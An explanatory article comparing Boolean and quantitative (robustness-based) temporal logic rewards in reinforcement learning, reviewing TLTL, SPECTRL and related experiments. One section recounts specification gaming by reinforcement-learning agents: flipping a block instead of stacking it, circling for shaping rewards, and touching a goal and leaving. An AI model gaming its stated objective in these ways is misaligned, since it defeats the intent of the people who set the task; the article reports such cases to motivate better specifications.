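# Quantitative and Boolean Temporal Logic Rewards in Reinforcement Learning: What the Experiments Compare and Show

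## What are quantitative and Boolean temporal logic rewards?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called a reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward in future. Somebody has to write the function that computes the reward, which is hard to do well by hand for a task with several stages and a few safety conditions. One alternative is to write the task as a formula in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time, and have software derive the reward from the formula.

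A reward can be derived from a temporal logic formula in two ways. A Boolean reward depends only on whether the agent's behaviour satisfies the formula, and is usually 1 if it does and 0 if it does not. A quantitative reward depends on how far the behaviour is from satisfying or violating the formula, so a near miss can get a higher reward than an attempt that comes nowhere close. The natural guess that agents learn faster from quantitative rewards is hard to test, because systems that use them usually differ from systems with Boolean rewards in other ways too.

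### States, actions and returns

Most researchers model the environment as a Markov decision process, which *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) describes as follows. At each time step the environment is in some state, such as the position and velocity of a robot. The agent picks an action according to its policy, which gives the probability of each available action in each state. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action, and the agent receives a reward. The states and actions of one episode form a trajectory.

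The return is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives after ten steps adds about 0.35 to the return, so discounting favours agents that finish early. The goal of learning is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

A standard reward function takes a single step as its input: a state, an action and the next state. Many tasks need rewards that also depend on earlier steps. In *LTL and Beyond*, Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues give the example of opening a freezer door, taking something out and then closing the door. Whether closing the door deserves a reward depends on what happened before. Such rewards are called "non-Markovian", and temporal logic is a compact way to write them down.

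### Formulas about trajectories

A specification is built from atomic predicates, which are basic conditions on a single state. For example, a specification for a robot that has to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle needs two predicates. "Near" is true when the robot is within distance 1 of the goal, and "clear" is true when its distance from the obstacle is above 0.

Temporal operators turn such conditions into statements about a whole trajectory. "Eventually near" is true if the robot is near the goal on at least one step. "Always clear" is true if the robot is clear of the obstacle on every step. "A until B" is true if B holds on some step and A holds on every step before it. Logicians often define "eventually" and "always" in terms of "until", as *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation* (Bozkurt, Belta and Lin, 2025) does. "Eventually A"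 is then short for "true until A", and "always A" means that "not A" never happens.

Nesting one "eventually" inside another expresses a sequence. Camacho and colleagues use a game in which the agent builds a bridge by collecting wood and iron in either order and then visiting a factory. Their formula requires the agent to eventually have wood and, from that point, eventually use the factory; a matching clause covers the iron. Other languages have a separate operator for order. *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (Li, Vasile and Belta, 2016) adds "A then B", which is true if B holds on some step and A held at least once before it. *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani, 2020) describes SPECTRL, which joins subtasks with a semicolon, like commands in a program.

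The robot's full specification is "eventually near, and always clear".

Several logics share these operators. Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes infinite sequences of true-or-false propositions, and its variant LTLf describes finite ones. Signal temporal logic (STL) uses inequalities over real-valued measurements and can put time limits on its operators. Li and colleagues wanted numerical predicates without compulsory time limits, because someone who asks a robot to put a beer in the fridge rarely knows how many seconds each movement should take, and a badly chosen limit can make a feasible task impossible.

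### From a formula to a reward of 1 or 0

Software can translate an LTLf formula into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that changes state according to which predicates are true at each step. If the automaton is in a state marked as accepting when the trajectory ends, the trajectory satisfies the formula.

Three automaton states are enough for the robot. The automaton starts in "searching" and moves to "arrived", the only accepting state, if the robot comes near the goal while clear of the obstacle. If the robot ever touches the obstacle, even after arriving, the automaton moves to "crashed" and stays there. Suppose an episode has three steps, with goal distances 5, 3 and 0.4 and obstacle clearances 2, 0.5 and 1. The automaton stays in "searching" for two steps, moves to "arrived" on the third, and the episode ends with a reward of 1.

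Camacho and colleagues translate the formula into an automaton and attach a reward to every transition that ends in an accepting state. The result is a reward machine, a finite automaton that tracks progress through a task and emits rewards. An agent that stays in an accepting state would collect the reward again at every step, so in their coffee-delivery example the formula has an extra clause that prevents a second reward. In the worst case, the size of the automaton grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, although the translation tools work well in practice.

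If an episode ends with a reward of 1 when its trajectory satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise, the expected reward without discounting is the satisfaction probability, the chance that the policy produces a satisfying trajectory. Infinite trajectories have no end at which to give this reward. They usually count as satisfying the formula if the automaton passes through accepting states infinitely often. For this case, Bozkurt, Belta and Lin use a reward whose expected return approaches the satisfaction probability as the discount factor approaches 1.

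To earn the reward, a policy may need to know which parts of the task are already done. One of the SPECTRL tasks is to reach a place q and then a place p. If the robot is halfway between them, it should go to q if it has not yet visited q, and to p if it has. A policy whose only input is the robot's position must behave identically in both cases, so it cannot reliably do the task by the direct route. Adding the automaton state to the policy's input solves this problem. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that the rewards depend on history when defined over environment states alone, but not when defined over pairs of environment state and machine state. The space of such pairs is called the product, and for LTL tasks *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) notes that policies with no memory beyond the current pair are sufficient. A program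 does not have to construct the whole product in advance. As *One Subgoal at a Time* (2025) explains, it can update the automaton state at each step from the predicates that are true.

Some tasks don't require memory. The robot with one goal and one obstacle can steer around the obstacle, reach the goal and stay there using only its current position. Leaving out memory may therefore ruin the results on one benchmark without harming those on another.

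### How quantitative semantics grades a trajectory

Quantitative semantics replaces "true" and "false" with a real number, the robustness of the formula on a trajectory. The idea comes from the testing of physical systems. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, compared two signals that both satisfied the rule "if the value drops below −10, it must rise above 10 within 2 time units". One satisfied it comfortably and the other only barely, so a little noise was enough to make the second signal break it. They defined robustness as how much a signal can be disturbed before the formula's truth value changes. Because this is hard to compute directly, they also gave recursive rules for computing a safe underestimate.

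Donzé and Maler (2010) restated the rules for STL in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*. These rules remain the standard, and *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) uses them. Each atomic predicate gets a function that is positive when the predicate is true and negative when it is false. The operators combine the values of these functions. In the table, ρ stands for robustness.

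| Formula | True when | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| f > 0 | f is above 0 on the current step | the value of f |
| not A | A is false | −ρ(A) |
| A and B | both are true | the smaller of ρ(A) and ρ(B) |
| A or B | at least one is true | the larger of ρ(A) and ρ(B) |
| eventually A | A is true on some step | the largest ρ(A) over all steps |
| always A | A is true on every step | the smallest ρ(A) over all steps |
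| A until B | B is true on some step, and A on every earlier step | for each step, take the smaller of ρ(B) there and the lowest earlier ρ(A); then the largest of these |
| A then B | B is true on some step, and A on at least one earlier step | as for "until", but with the highest earlier ρ(A) |

The rules for the temporal operators follow from the rules for "and" and "or". "Always clear" over three steps means "clear on step 1, and clear on step 2, and clear on step 3", so it takes the minimum over those steps. *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specification* (2017) describes the temporal operators as "and" and "or" along the time axis.

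A formula is true when its robustness is positive and false when its robustness is negative. This is because robustness computes "and" as a minimum, which is positive only when both values are, and "or" as a maximum, which is positive when at least one value is. When robustness is zero, Donzé and Maler count the formula as true, Jothimurugan and colleagues count it as false, and the sign rule that Li and colleagues give doesn't cover the case.

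The robot example can use SPECTRL's functions, which are 1 minus the distance to the goal for "near" and the distance to the obstacle for "clear". On the successful trajectory, the goal distances 5, 3 and 0.4 give "near" the values −4, −2 and 0.6. "Eventually near" takes the largest of these, 0.6, and "always clear" takes the smallest clearance, 0.5. The "and" takes the smaller of the two results, so the robustness is 0.5. Now suppose the clearances stay the same and only the distances to the goal change.

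| Trajectory | Goal distances | Robustness | Boolean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| reaches the goal | 5, 3, 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| stops just short | 5, 3, 1.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| stays far away | 5, 5, 5 | −4 | 0 |

The Boolean reward is 0 for both failures, so an agent that has produced only these two trajectories gets no signal favoring the one that nearly worked. The quantitative reward is 3.8 higher for the near miss, and this difference is the reason to use a graded reward.

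The successful trajectory has a robustness of 0.5. By a theorem of Donzé and Maler, any trajectory whose predicate values stay within 0.5 of the original ones at every step also satisfies the formula. The 0.5 comes only from the clearance on the second step, so it would be the same if the robot had ended 0.1 from the goal instead of 0.4. In the two failures, only the closest approach to the goal determines the robustness. Because the minimum and maximum keep only the critical value, some later systems use other formulas.

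The robustness values also depend on the functions the designer chooses for the predicates. Jothimurugan and colleagues require only that a function be positive exactly when its predicate is true and that larger values mean a greater degree of truth. Many functions meet these conditions, and they can rank trajectories differently. Suppose the robot gets within 0.4 of the goal but passes 0.3 deep into the obstacle on the way. SPECTRL's function gives a clearance of 0 inside the obstacle, so the robustness is 0, which is higher than the −0.2 of the robot that stopped just short without touching anything. Fainekos and Pappas use a signed distance, which is negative inside a forbidden region, so the crash scores −0.3 and ranks below the near miss. The formula is the same under both functions, and the Boolean reward is 0 for both trajectories.

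Robustness, like acceptance, depends on history. Computing the robot's score during an episode requires keeping track of the closest approach and the smallest clearance so far, which are real numbers that a finite automaton cannot store. SPECTRL therefore uses a task monitor, an automaton with numerical registers, and adds both the monitor's state and its registers to the environment state. Another common approach is to add the recent past to the state itself, but Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, object that this becomes intractable when the formula spans a long period. Li and colleagues instead computed robustness once, at the end of each trajectory, and used it as a single reward.

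### Sparse rewards, specification gaming and vacuous satisfaction

A sparse reward is zero on almost every step, while a dense reward gives information on most steps. Rewards from logical formulas tend to be sparse, as Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues (2026) note in *Do It for HER*. Sparse rewards are hard to learn from because an agent that has never completed the task by accident has received only zeros. The usual response is reward shaping, which adds or changes rewards to give credit for partial progress.

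Whether a reward is quantitative or Boolean is separate from whether it is dense or sparse. The robustness reward of Li and colleagues is quantitative but sparse, because it grades every trajectory but arrives only once per episode. A Boolean reward can be dense if the designer rewards the agent for each transition that brings the automaton closer to acceptance, without measuring any distances. An experiment that compares a dense quantitative reward with a sparse Boolean one changes both properties at once.

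Faster learning helps little if the agent learns the wrong behaviour. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behaviour that meets the stated objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one example, the designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. In another, a boat-racing agent had a shaping reward for hitting green blocks along the course, and it circled to hit the same blocks repeatedly instead of finishing the race.

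Temporal logic is appealing partly because it removes some opportunities for a robot to exploit its reward. Li and colleagues offer their method as an answer to exploitable hand-made rewards, such as a reward for cleaning up messes that teaches a robot to make messes first. A formula can still leave something out. "Eventually near, and always clear" does not require the robot to stay at the goal, so a robot that touches the edge of the goal region and drives off again has satisfied it. That robot receives the full Boolean reward, and its robustness is positive too. If the designer wanted the robot to stay, the fault is in the formula, and switching from one reward to the other will not fix it.

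Vacuous satisfaction is a special case with a longer history in hardware and software verification. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2010) gives the example of the rule "every request is eventually followed by an acknowledgment", which holds in any system that never makes a request. The paper quotes IBM researchers who found that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem. Reinforcement learning tasks contain similar rules. One from Camacho and colleagues requires the agent to stay in the shed whenever it is night. If every episode ends before night, the agent satisfies this rule without having to learn where the shed is.

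### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Suppose one agent trains on a quantitative reward, another trains on a Boolean reward, and the first does better. We can attribute the difference to the graded reward only if both agents had the same formula and predicates, policy memory, learning algorithm, and evaluation measure.

The formula is the easiest of these to overlook. Li and colleagues tested robustness against a "discrete" reward on a simulated arm that had to reach a goal and avoid two obstacles. Their formula required the arm to reach a point within 0.2 of the goal and remain there, and never to enter an obstacle. The discrete reward was 5 within 0.2 of the goal, −2 inside an obstacle and 0 elsewhere. This hand-made reward is not a Boolean version of the formula, because time at the goal can outweigh a collision, whereas a single collision makes the formula false. A difference in results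 could therefore come from the grading or from the change of task. The predicates matter for a similar reason, since the order of the crash and the near miss reversed when only the distance function changed.

Memory has a large effect on any task whose steps must be done in order. Jothimurugan and colleagues criticise the method of Li and colleagues for lacking anything like a task monitor. If SPECTRL beats that method on a task such as "reach q, then p", the result is evidence for the monitor but little evidence about grading, because both methods use graded rewards. Camacho and colleagues handled this better by giving their baseline, an ordinary learning agent, the state of the reward machine as part of its input.

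Those experiments also show how much the learning algorithm can contribute. Every agent earned 1 for completing a task and 0 on all other steps. One used standard Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience. Another used QRM, a variant that works out what each experience would have been worth in every state of the reward machine. QRM learned far faster. A paper that paired QRM with one reward and plain Q-learning with the other would have reported a large gap caused by the algorithms rather than the semantics. The comparison by Li and colleagues is sound on this point, because they trained the hand-made rewards with the same episode-based algorithm they used for robustness, as well as with a more elaborate step-based one.

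The evaluation measure can unintentionally favour one kind of reward. Li and colleagues judged the final policies by their robustness, which only one group of agents had trained on. Satisfaction probability can likewise favour Boolean rewards, since it is the expected value of an undiscounted Boolean reward. There is still a stronger case for using it as the main measure, because it measures how often the agent satisfies the specification. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai make it their objective and also report expected robustness, so readers can see whether an agent that does better on one measure does worse on the other.

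## Do the two rewards favour the same policy?

On a single trajectory, the two semantics agree unless the robustness is exactly zero. *Temporal-Logical Stochastic Processes* (Renganathan, 2026) shows that if the robustness has no chance of being exactly zero, the satisfaction probability equals the probability of positive robustness.

When the environment is random, however, the two rewards can rank policies differently. One policy then produces many trajectories, and the agent learns to maximise an average over them. That average is the share of trajectories that score above zero if the reward is Boolean, and the mean score if it is quantitative.

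### Averaging over successes and failures

Suppose an agent has to choose between two policies.

| Policy | Outcomes | Satisfaction probability | Expected robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | always succeeds, with margin 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| B | succeeds 80% of the time with margin 1, fails 20% of the time with −0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

B's expected robustness is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−0.5) = 0.7. The Boolean reward therefore favours A and the quantitative reward favours B, although both classify every trajectory from either policy the same way, as a success or a failure. B would still have the higher expected robustness if it succeeded only 41% of the time, because the large margins of its successes would outweigh its failures.

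Bartocci, Bortolussi and colleagues (2013), in *On the Robustness of Temporal Properties for Stochastic Models*, give the general formula behind this calculation. Expected robustness equals the satisfaction probability times the average score of the successes, plus the failure probability times the average score of the failures. They warn that expected robustness can be large even when the satisfaction probability is small.

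Bartocci and colleagues also measured the correlation between satisfaction probability and average robustness in a model of four chemical reactions, where the number of molecules of one substance settles at either a low or a high level. Their formula required the number to reach 300 within 10 time units and stay there for 15. It held in about 46% of simulations. Average robustness was 170 in the simulations that satisfied the formula, −240 in those that didn't, and −53 overall. The correlation was 0.84 when they varied the threshold of 300 and 0.97 when they varied a reaction rate. These high correlations are only weak evidence that the two rewards will favour the same policy in reinforcement learning. The experiments stepped through parameter values in order, whereas a learning agent searches for the policy with the highest score, and the two measures may disagree about that policy.

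B's larger margins are useful because policy A may fail every time if the real robot's measurements differ from the simulator's by 0.2. But a designer who needs a margin of 0.5 can tighten every predicate in the formula by 0.5, which lowers every trajectory's robustness by 0.5. The Boolean reward then favours B too, since B satisfies the new formula 80% of the time and A never does.

### Margins, units and sums

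The two rewards can also lead to different behaviour when there is no trade-off between success and margin. Every satisfying trajectory earns the same Boolean reward, so an agent has no reason to pass an obstacle at a distance of 0.5 instead of 0.1, whereas robustness is higher at 0.5. The rewards also differ when no policy can satisfy the formula. Every policy then has a satisfaction probability of 0, so a Boolean learner may end up with any of them, as Jones, Aksaray and colleagues (2015) point out in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning*. Maximising robustness leads to the policy that comes closest to satisfying the formula.

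The two rewards can also disagree because of the predicates' units. The robustness of a conjunction is the minimum of its parts' scores, even if one is in metres and the other in metres per second. Suppose the formula in the example above combines a distance requirement with a speed limit, and that distance determines the score whenever a policy succeeds, while speed determines it when B fails. If the designer rewrites the speeds in centimetres per second, B's score when it fails goes from −0.5 to −50 and its expected robustness drops from 0.7 to −9.2, so the quantitative reward now favours A. The satisfaction probabilities stay the same because the trajectories have not changed.

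Researchers who search for inputs that make a system violate its specification call this the "scale problem". *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (2019) describes how one part of a formula can completely mask another, so that the success of the search depends on the choice of units. Li and colleagues met the problem when they trained a Baxter robot to put bread in a toaster. The gripper's position ran from 0 to 100, while errors in the arm's position were fractions of a metre. With raw values, a gripper that is 40 units off scores −40 and an arm that is 0.3 metres off scores −0.3, so moving the arm closer does not change the minimum. Li and colleagues rescaled the gripper predicates by hand, and warned that without this step an agent might work on only one subtask.

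*Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* (2026) recommends dividing each quantity by its known operating range. This removes the units, but the designer still has to choose the ranges, and a different choice can change which policy has the higher expected robustness.

The last disagreement arises when a system gives robustness as a reward at every step instead of once at the end. Balakrishnan and Deshmukh, in *Structured Reward Shaping using Signal Temporal Logic specifications*, objected that a single final score rewards every state in an episode equally, whether or not it helped. They computed robustness over short windows, 15 steps long in a task where a cart balances a pole. They noted that these values differ from the robustness of the whole trajectory, so an agent that maximises their sum may learn a different task.

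For example, a robot might have the task "eventually near", scored with SPECTRL's function, 1 minus the distance to the goal. It starts behind a wall, at distance 2 from the goal. One route leads around the wall, with distances 2, 4 and 0.5. Another leads up to the wall and stops there, with distances 2, 1.2 and 1.2.

| Route | Value of "near" at each step | Robustness of the trajectory | Sum over steps |
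|---|---|---|---|
| around the wall | −1, −3, 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.5 |
| up to the wall | −1, −0.2, −0.2 | −0.2 | −1.4 |

The sum is higher for the route that fails, but per-step rewards can avoid this. *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning* (Krsmanović and Finkbeiner, 2026) rewards each step with the change in the robustness of the trajectory so far. Without discounting, these changes add up to the final robustness minus the initial robustness, so the total is 1.5 for the successful route and 0.8 for the other. SPECTRL shapes rewards differently but also preserves the order of trajectories.

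### Training for both objectives on the same tasks

Aksaray, Jones and colleagues (2016), in *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, trained one agent for satisfaction probability and another for expected robustness, then measured both policies on both quantities. The agents could move in eight directions on a grid or stay put, and each move went as intended with probability 0.93. Both agents had the same formula, learning algorithm, number of episodes and memory, which held just enough recent positions to evaluate the inner part of the formula.

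Q-learning maximises a sum of rewards. The robustness of "eventually φ" is a maximum over steps and that of "always φ" is a minimum, so neither fits. Aksaray and colleagues therefore replaced the maximum of n numbers with a smooth approximation called log-sum-exp:

(1/β) · log(exp(βx₁) + … + exp(βxₙ))

This approximation is never below the true maximum and exceeds it by at most (log n)/β. They set β to 50, so with 8 steps the error is at most about 0.04. For a minimum, they used the same expression with the signs reversed. They then dropped the logarithm and the factor 1/β, which left a sum with one term per step. In the table, r is the robustness of φ on the remembered positions.

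| Formula | Reward when training for robustness | Reward when training for satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| eventually φ | exp(βr) | exp(β) if φ holds, otherwise 1 |
| always φ | −exp(−βr) | −exp(−β) if φ holds, otherwise −1 |

In the corner task, the agent had 7 steps to cross a 6 × 6 grid and enter a block of four cells in the far corner. In the shuttle task, on a 4 × 4 grid, it had to visit each of two diagonally adjacent cells at least once in every window from t to t + 2, for t from 0 to 12. Training took 1,700 episodes for the corner task and 2,000 for the shuttle task. Aksaray and colleagues then ran each policy 1,000 times on the corner task and 500 times on the shuttle task.

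| Task | Trained for | Satisfaction probability | Expected robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | satisfaction | 0.999 | 0.523 |
| Corner | robustness | 1.000 | 1.497 |
| Shuttle | satisfaction | 0.732 | 0.084 |
| Shuttle | robustness | 0.936 | 0.422 |

On the corner task, both agents almost always succeeded, but they stopped in different places. The cell deepest in the corner has a margin of 1.5, and the other three have 0.5. The agent trained for robustness went to the deepest cell nearly every time, while the other usually went only as far as the task required.

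The shuttle result is more surprising, because the agent trained for robustness was better even at satisfying the formula. A preference for larger margins cannot explain this. Each target is a single cell and the agent's position always counts as the centre of a cell, so every success scores exactly 0.5. Bartocci and colleagues' equation then gives an average score for failures of about −0.7 for the agent trained for robustness and −1.1 for the other, so the first agent also failed by less on average.

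Aksaray and colleagues attribute the gap to "partial credit". The robustness reward is higher when the agent almost shuttles correctly than when it moves aimlessly, which directs the search towards policies that work. The Boolean reward is the same in both cases, so the agent searches more or less at random until it satisfies the formula. This search takes longer if few policies satisfy the formula.

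This explains learning speed but is not an argument against satisfaction probability as a goal. An agent that had maximised satisfaction probability would have reached at least 0.936, since a policy with that probability exists. Aksaray and colleagues derived a bound which implies that their approximation should cause a shortfall of at most 0.05 on the shuttle task, but the actual shortfall was 0.20. Incomplete training is one likely cause. Their learning rate shrinks by 5% with every episode, so by episode 200 each update corrects less than 0.01% of the error in an estimate. Their convergence theorem requires learning rates whose sum is infinite, but these add up to 19.

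The approximation is another possible cause, because the derivation of the bound contains a mistake. Aksaray and colleagues argue that dropping the logarithm cannot change which policy is best, since a larger sum always has a larger logarithm. That is true of single trajectories but not of averages over random ones. In an "eventually" task with β = 50, a 1% chance of margin 1 has a higher expected reward than a guaranteed margin of 0.9, because exp(50) is about 148 times exp(45). In an "always" task, failures have the largest effect instead. The penalty for a step with robustness −0.5 is exp(25), or about 72 billion, while the penalty for a step with positive robustness is less than 1. An agent trained on this reward would choose policy A over policy B, even though policy B has the higher expected robustness.

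The reward for satisfaction has a different distortion, because it counts steps. In an "always" task, each violating step subtracts 1 from the return and each satisfying step subtracts almost nothing. A policy that violates φ on one step of every episode therefore scores −1. A policy that violates it on six steps in 20% of episodes, and never in the rest, scores −1.2. The second policy scores lower even though it satisfies the formula in 80% of episodes and the first never does. On the shuttle task, the Boolean agent therefore got partial credit for the number of steps on which φ held, but no credit for coming close on the steps where φ failed. Venkataraman, Aksaray and Seiler (2020), in *Tractable Reinforcement Learning of Signal Temporal Logic Objectives*, kept the same step-counting reward and the same bound when they replaced the memory of past positions with a more compact one.

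Jones and colleagues avoided these exponentials in an earlier experiment. Their algorithm works backwards after each episode ends, carrying the maximum or minimum from step to step. One task was to reach a region and then stay out of it for a while. After 300 training episodes, both agents satisfied the formula in all 500 test runs, with a mean robustness of 0.26 for the agent trained for robustness and 0.23 for the agent trained for satisfaction. Another task was to visit two kinds of region every 4 time units. After 1,200 training episodes, the agent trained for robustness always succeeded and the agent trained for satisfaction never did. Jones and colleagues also attribute this result to partial credit, and add that with unlimited training the agent trained for satisfaction should do at least as well as the one trained for robustness.

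Together, the two papers are good evidence that a graded reward can speed up learning on a task that few policies satisfy. But each reports only one trained policy per reward and task, so neither shows how much the gap between the rewards would vary if training were repeated.

### When maximising robustness also maximises satisfaction

Jones and colleagues also tried to prove that in some settings the policy with the highest expected robustness has the highest satisfaction probability too. Their proposition covers formulas of the form "eventually φ" and rests on three assumptions:

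- The agent's remembered positions always settle whether φ holds.
- Robustness has a finite upper and lower limit.
- States deeper inside the satisfying region, counted in moves from its border, are at least as likely to exceed any given robustness as states that are less deep or outside.

These assumptions do not guarantee that the two rewards favour the same policy. In the proof, the satisfaction probability rises while the margins of successes and failures stay fixed, but a change of policy usually changes all three. Suppose a robot can head for a small goal region or a large one. It always reaches the small one, with margin 0.1. It reaches the large one in 80% of attempts, with margin 1, and stops 0.5 short in the rest. This example can meet all three assumptions, yet it presents the same choice as the one between A and B.

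The argument does hold under a stricter condition, which is that successes have the same average margin a under every policy and failures fall short by the same average amount b. If p is the satisfaction probability, the expected robustness is then p(a + b) − b, which increases with p, so both rewards rank all policies identically. The shuttle task meets the first half of this condition, since its successes always score 0.5.

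Krsmanović and Finkbeiner have a sounder result for environments without randomness. Their reward combines the changes in robustness with a penalty for each step that violates a safety condition, so an agent's return depends on the final robustness minus the accumulated penalties. They assume that each action has a fixed result, that episodes have a limited length and a predictable end, and that the agent has finitely many actions. They also assume that from almost every starting state, some trajectory has a positive score after penalties. Under these conditions, every policy with the highest expected return satisfies the task with probability 1, because the agent can choose its trajectory, no violating trajectory scores above zero, and a better one is available. The result does not cover the simulated arm of Li and colleagues, because they added random noise to its movements.

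For random environments, Krsmanović and Finkbeiner prove only that the satisfaction probability is at least the expected score divided by the highest score any trajectory can reach. If no penalties apply and the highest possible score is 1, this lower bound is 0.1 for policy A and 0.7 for policy B, while their true satisfaction probabilities are 1 and 0.8. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner acknowledge that a policy that usually succeeds by a wide margin but sometimes fails can outscore one that always succeeds narrowly.

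The limit becomes useful when a policy's average score is close to the maximum. On the corner task, the agent trained for robustness averaged 1.497 out of a possible 1.5, so it must have satisfied the formula at least 99.8% of the time. On the shuttle task, an average of 0.422 out of 0.5 implies a satisfaction rate of at least 84%, and the measured rate was 93.6%.

A designer who cares about both quantities can avoid relying on such conditions by setting a minimum satisfaction probability and maximising robustness among the policies that meet it. A minimum of 0.9 excludes policy B and selects A, despite A's small margin. Bartocci and colleagues did this for their chemical model, penalising satisfaction probabilities below 0.75. They adjusted one reaction rate and repeated the search ten times. The satisfaction probability averaged 1 and the robustness 349, so the two goals did not conflict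 in that model.

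## What did the SPECTRL experiments compare?

Aksaray and colleagues tested graded and Boolean rewards on grids of at most 36 cells. Two early systems, TLTL and SPECTRL, extended graded temporal logic rewards to the continuous spaces in which robots move. In both papers the graded reward beat its competitors. But neither paper trained an agent on a Boolean reward for the same formula, so the results don't separate the benefit of grading from the effect of anything else the competitors lacked.

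### Whole-trajectory robustness against hand-made rewards

TLTL stands for truncated linear temporal logic, the language that Li and colleagues designed. Later papers also use the name for Li and colleagues' method, which gives the agent a single reward at the end of a trajectory, equal to the robustness of the whole trajectory.

Li and colleagues simulated an arm that had three joints and moved in a plane. In task 1, its tip had to reach a goal and stay there while avoiding two obstacles. In task 2, the tip had to visit a red, a green and a blue goal in that order, without returning to any of them, while avoiding three obstacles. They trained agents with robustness as the reward and with two rewards that they wrote by hand.

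| Reward | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| discrete | 5 at the goal, −2 inside an obstacle, otherwise 0 | 5 for visiting goals in the right order, −5 for the wrong order, −2 inside an obstacle, otherwise 0 |
| distance | higher near the goal and far from obstacles | higher near the next goal and far from the other goals and the obstacles |

Each term of the distance reward needs a weight. Li and colleagues searched a grid of weights and reported the best result.

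Li and colleagues trained the agents with relative entropy policy search. This algorithm runs a batch of trajectories, gives each a weight that grows exponentially with its reward, and shifts the policy towards the heavily weighted ones, limiting the size of each shift. Training lasted 200 rounds for task 1 and 500 for task 2, with 20 or 30 trajectories per round (the paper gives both numbers). They repeated every combination with four random seeds and scored all the agents by robustness.

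The agents trained on robustness learned fastest and finished with the highest scores on both tasks. On task 1, the tuned distance reward did about as well. On task 2, robustness scored much higher than the other rewards, and the agent trained on the discrete reward learned nothing useful, which Li and colleagues attribute to how rarely it received that reward. They also trained agents on the hand-made rewards with a version of the algorithm that uses rewards step by step, but this helped only a little.

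A high discrete reward does not show that the agent satisfied the formula on either task. On task 1, time at the goal can make up for a collision. The mismatch is larger on task 2, where the formula requires the arm to leave each goal after one step and not return, but the discrete reward has no penalty for staying. An agent could therefore do well on the reward it trained on and badly on the robustness score that Li and colleagues used to judge it.

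A true Boolean reward might well have failed on task 2 too, since the agent would have received it only for visiting all three goals without a collision. This is a guess, because Li and colleagues did not run that experiment.

The Baxter robot trained on its toaster task for 80 rounds of ten attempts, each attempt lasting about six seconds. The policy trained on robustness succeeded in all ten test trials. The policy trained on a hand-made distance reward never learned when to open the gripper. Both rewards were graded, so this result supports deriving a graded reward from a formula over choosing its weights by hand, especially on a physical robot, where an exhaustive search for good weights takes too long.

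The arm's policy had separate parameters for every time step, so it could learn to head for the red goal early in the episode and the green goal later without keeping track of which goals it had visited. This matters for the later comparison with SPECTRL.

In *Automata-Guided Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Skill Composition*, Li, Ma and Belta (2017) returned to the method's main weakness, the lack of feedback until the episode ends. They added an automaton's state to the agent's input and gave a reward of 1 whenever the agent met a condition for leaving its current automaton state. The agent now had memory and more frequent rewards, but the rewards were no longer graded. SPECTRL also adds memory and partial credit, but keeps the rewards graded.

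### From a SPECTRL program to a reward

A SPECTRL specification combines predicates with four constructs.

| Construct | Satisfied when | Quantitative value |
|---|---|---|
| achieve b | b is true on some step | the highest value of b |
| φ ensuring b | φ is satisfied and b is true on every step | the smaller of φ's value and the lowest value of b |
| φ₁; φ₂ | an initial part of the trajectory satisfies φ₁ and the rest satisfies φ₂ | the smaller of the two values, at the split that makes it largest |
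| φ₁ or φ₂ | the trajectory satisfies at least one of them | the larger of the two values |

Jothimurugan and colleagues' software compiles the specification into a task monitor. For "reach q, then p, while avoiding the obstacle", the monitor's states record whether the robot still has to reach q, has reached q, or has also reached p. Its registers hold real numbers, such as how close the robot was to q when the monitor moved to the next state and the robot's smallest distance from the obstacle so far.

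The policy sees the monitor state and the registers, and it chooses between monitor transitions when several are possible. For example, when a robot is 0.9 away from q, the policy can count q as reached immediately, with a margin of 0.1, or move the robot closer first to store a larger margin.

The basic reward comes at the end of the episode. If the monitor is in a final state, the reward is computed from the registers, and for this task it is the smallest stored margin. Otherwise, the reward is minus infinity. Jothimurugan and colleagues prove that a trajectory satisfies the specification exactly when some sequence of monitor transitions gives it a positive reward. This unshaped reward is therefore higher for successes with larger margins, but it is the same for a near miss as for a robot that never moved.

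The shaped reward replaces minus infinity with partial credit. For a trajectory that ends in a non-final monitor state, it is

max α + 2C_u · (d − D) + C_l

The terms have the following meanings:

- α measures how close the agent is to triggering a transition out of its current monitor state. The formula takes the highest value of α since the agent entered that state.
- d is the depth of the monitor state, which is the length of the longest path to it from the start, not counting loops from a state to itself.
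- D is the greatest depth of any state in the monitor.
- C_u is an upper limit on the size of α, whether positive or negative, in non-final states.
- C_l is a lower limit on the reward in a final state.

Trajectories that end in a final state keep their unshaped reward.

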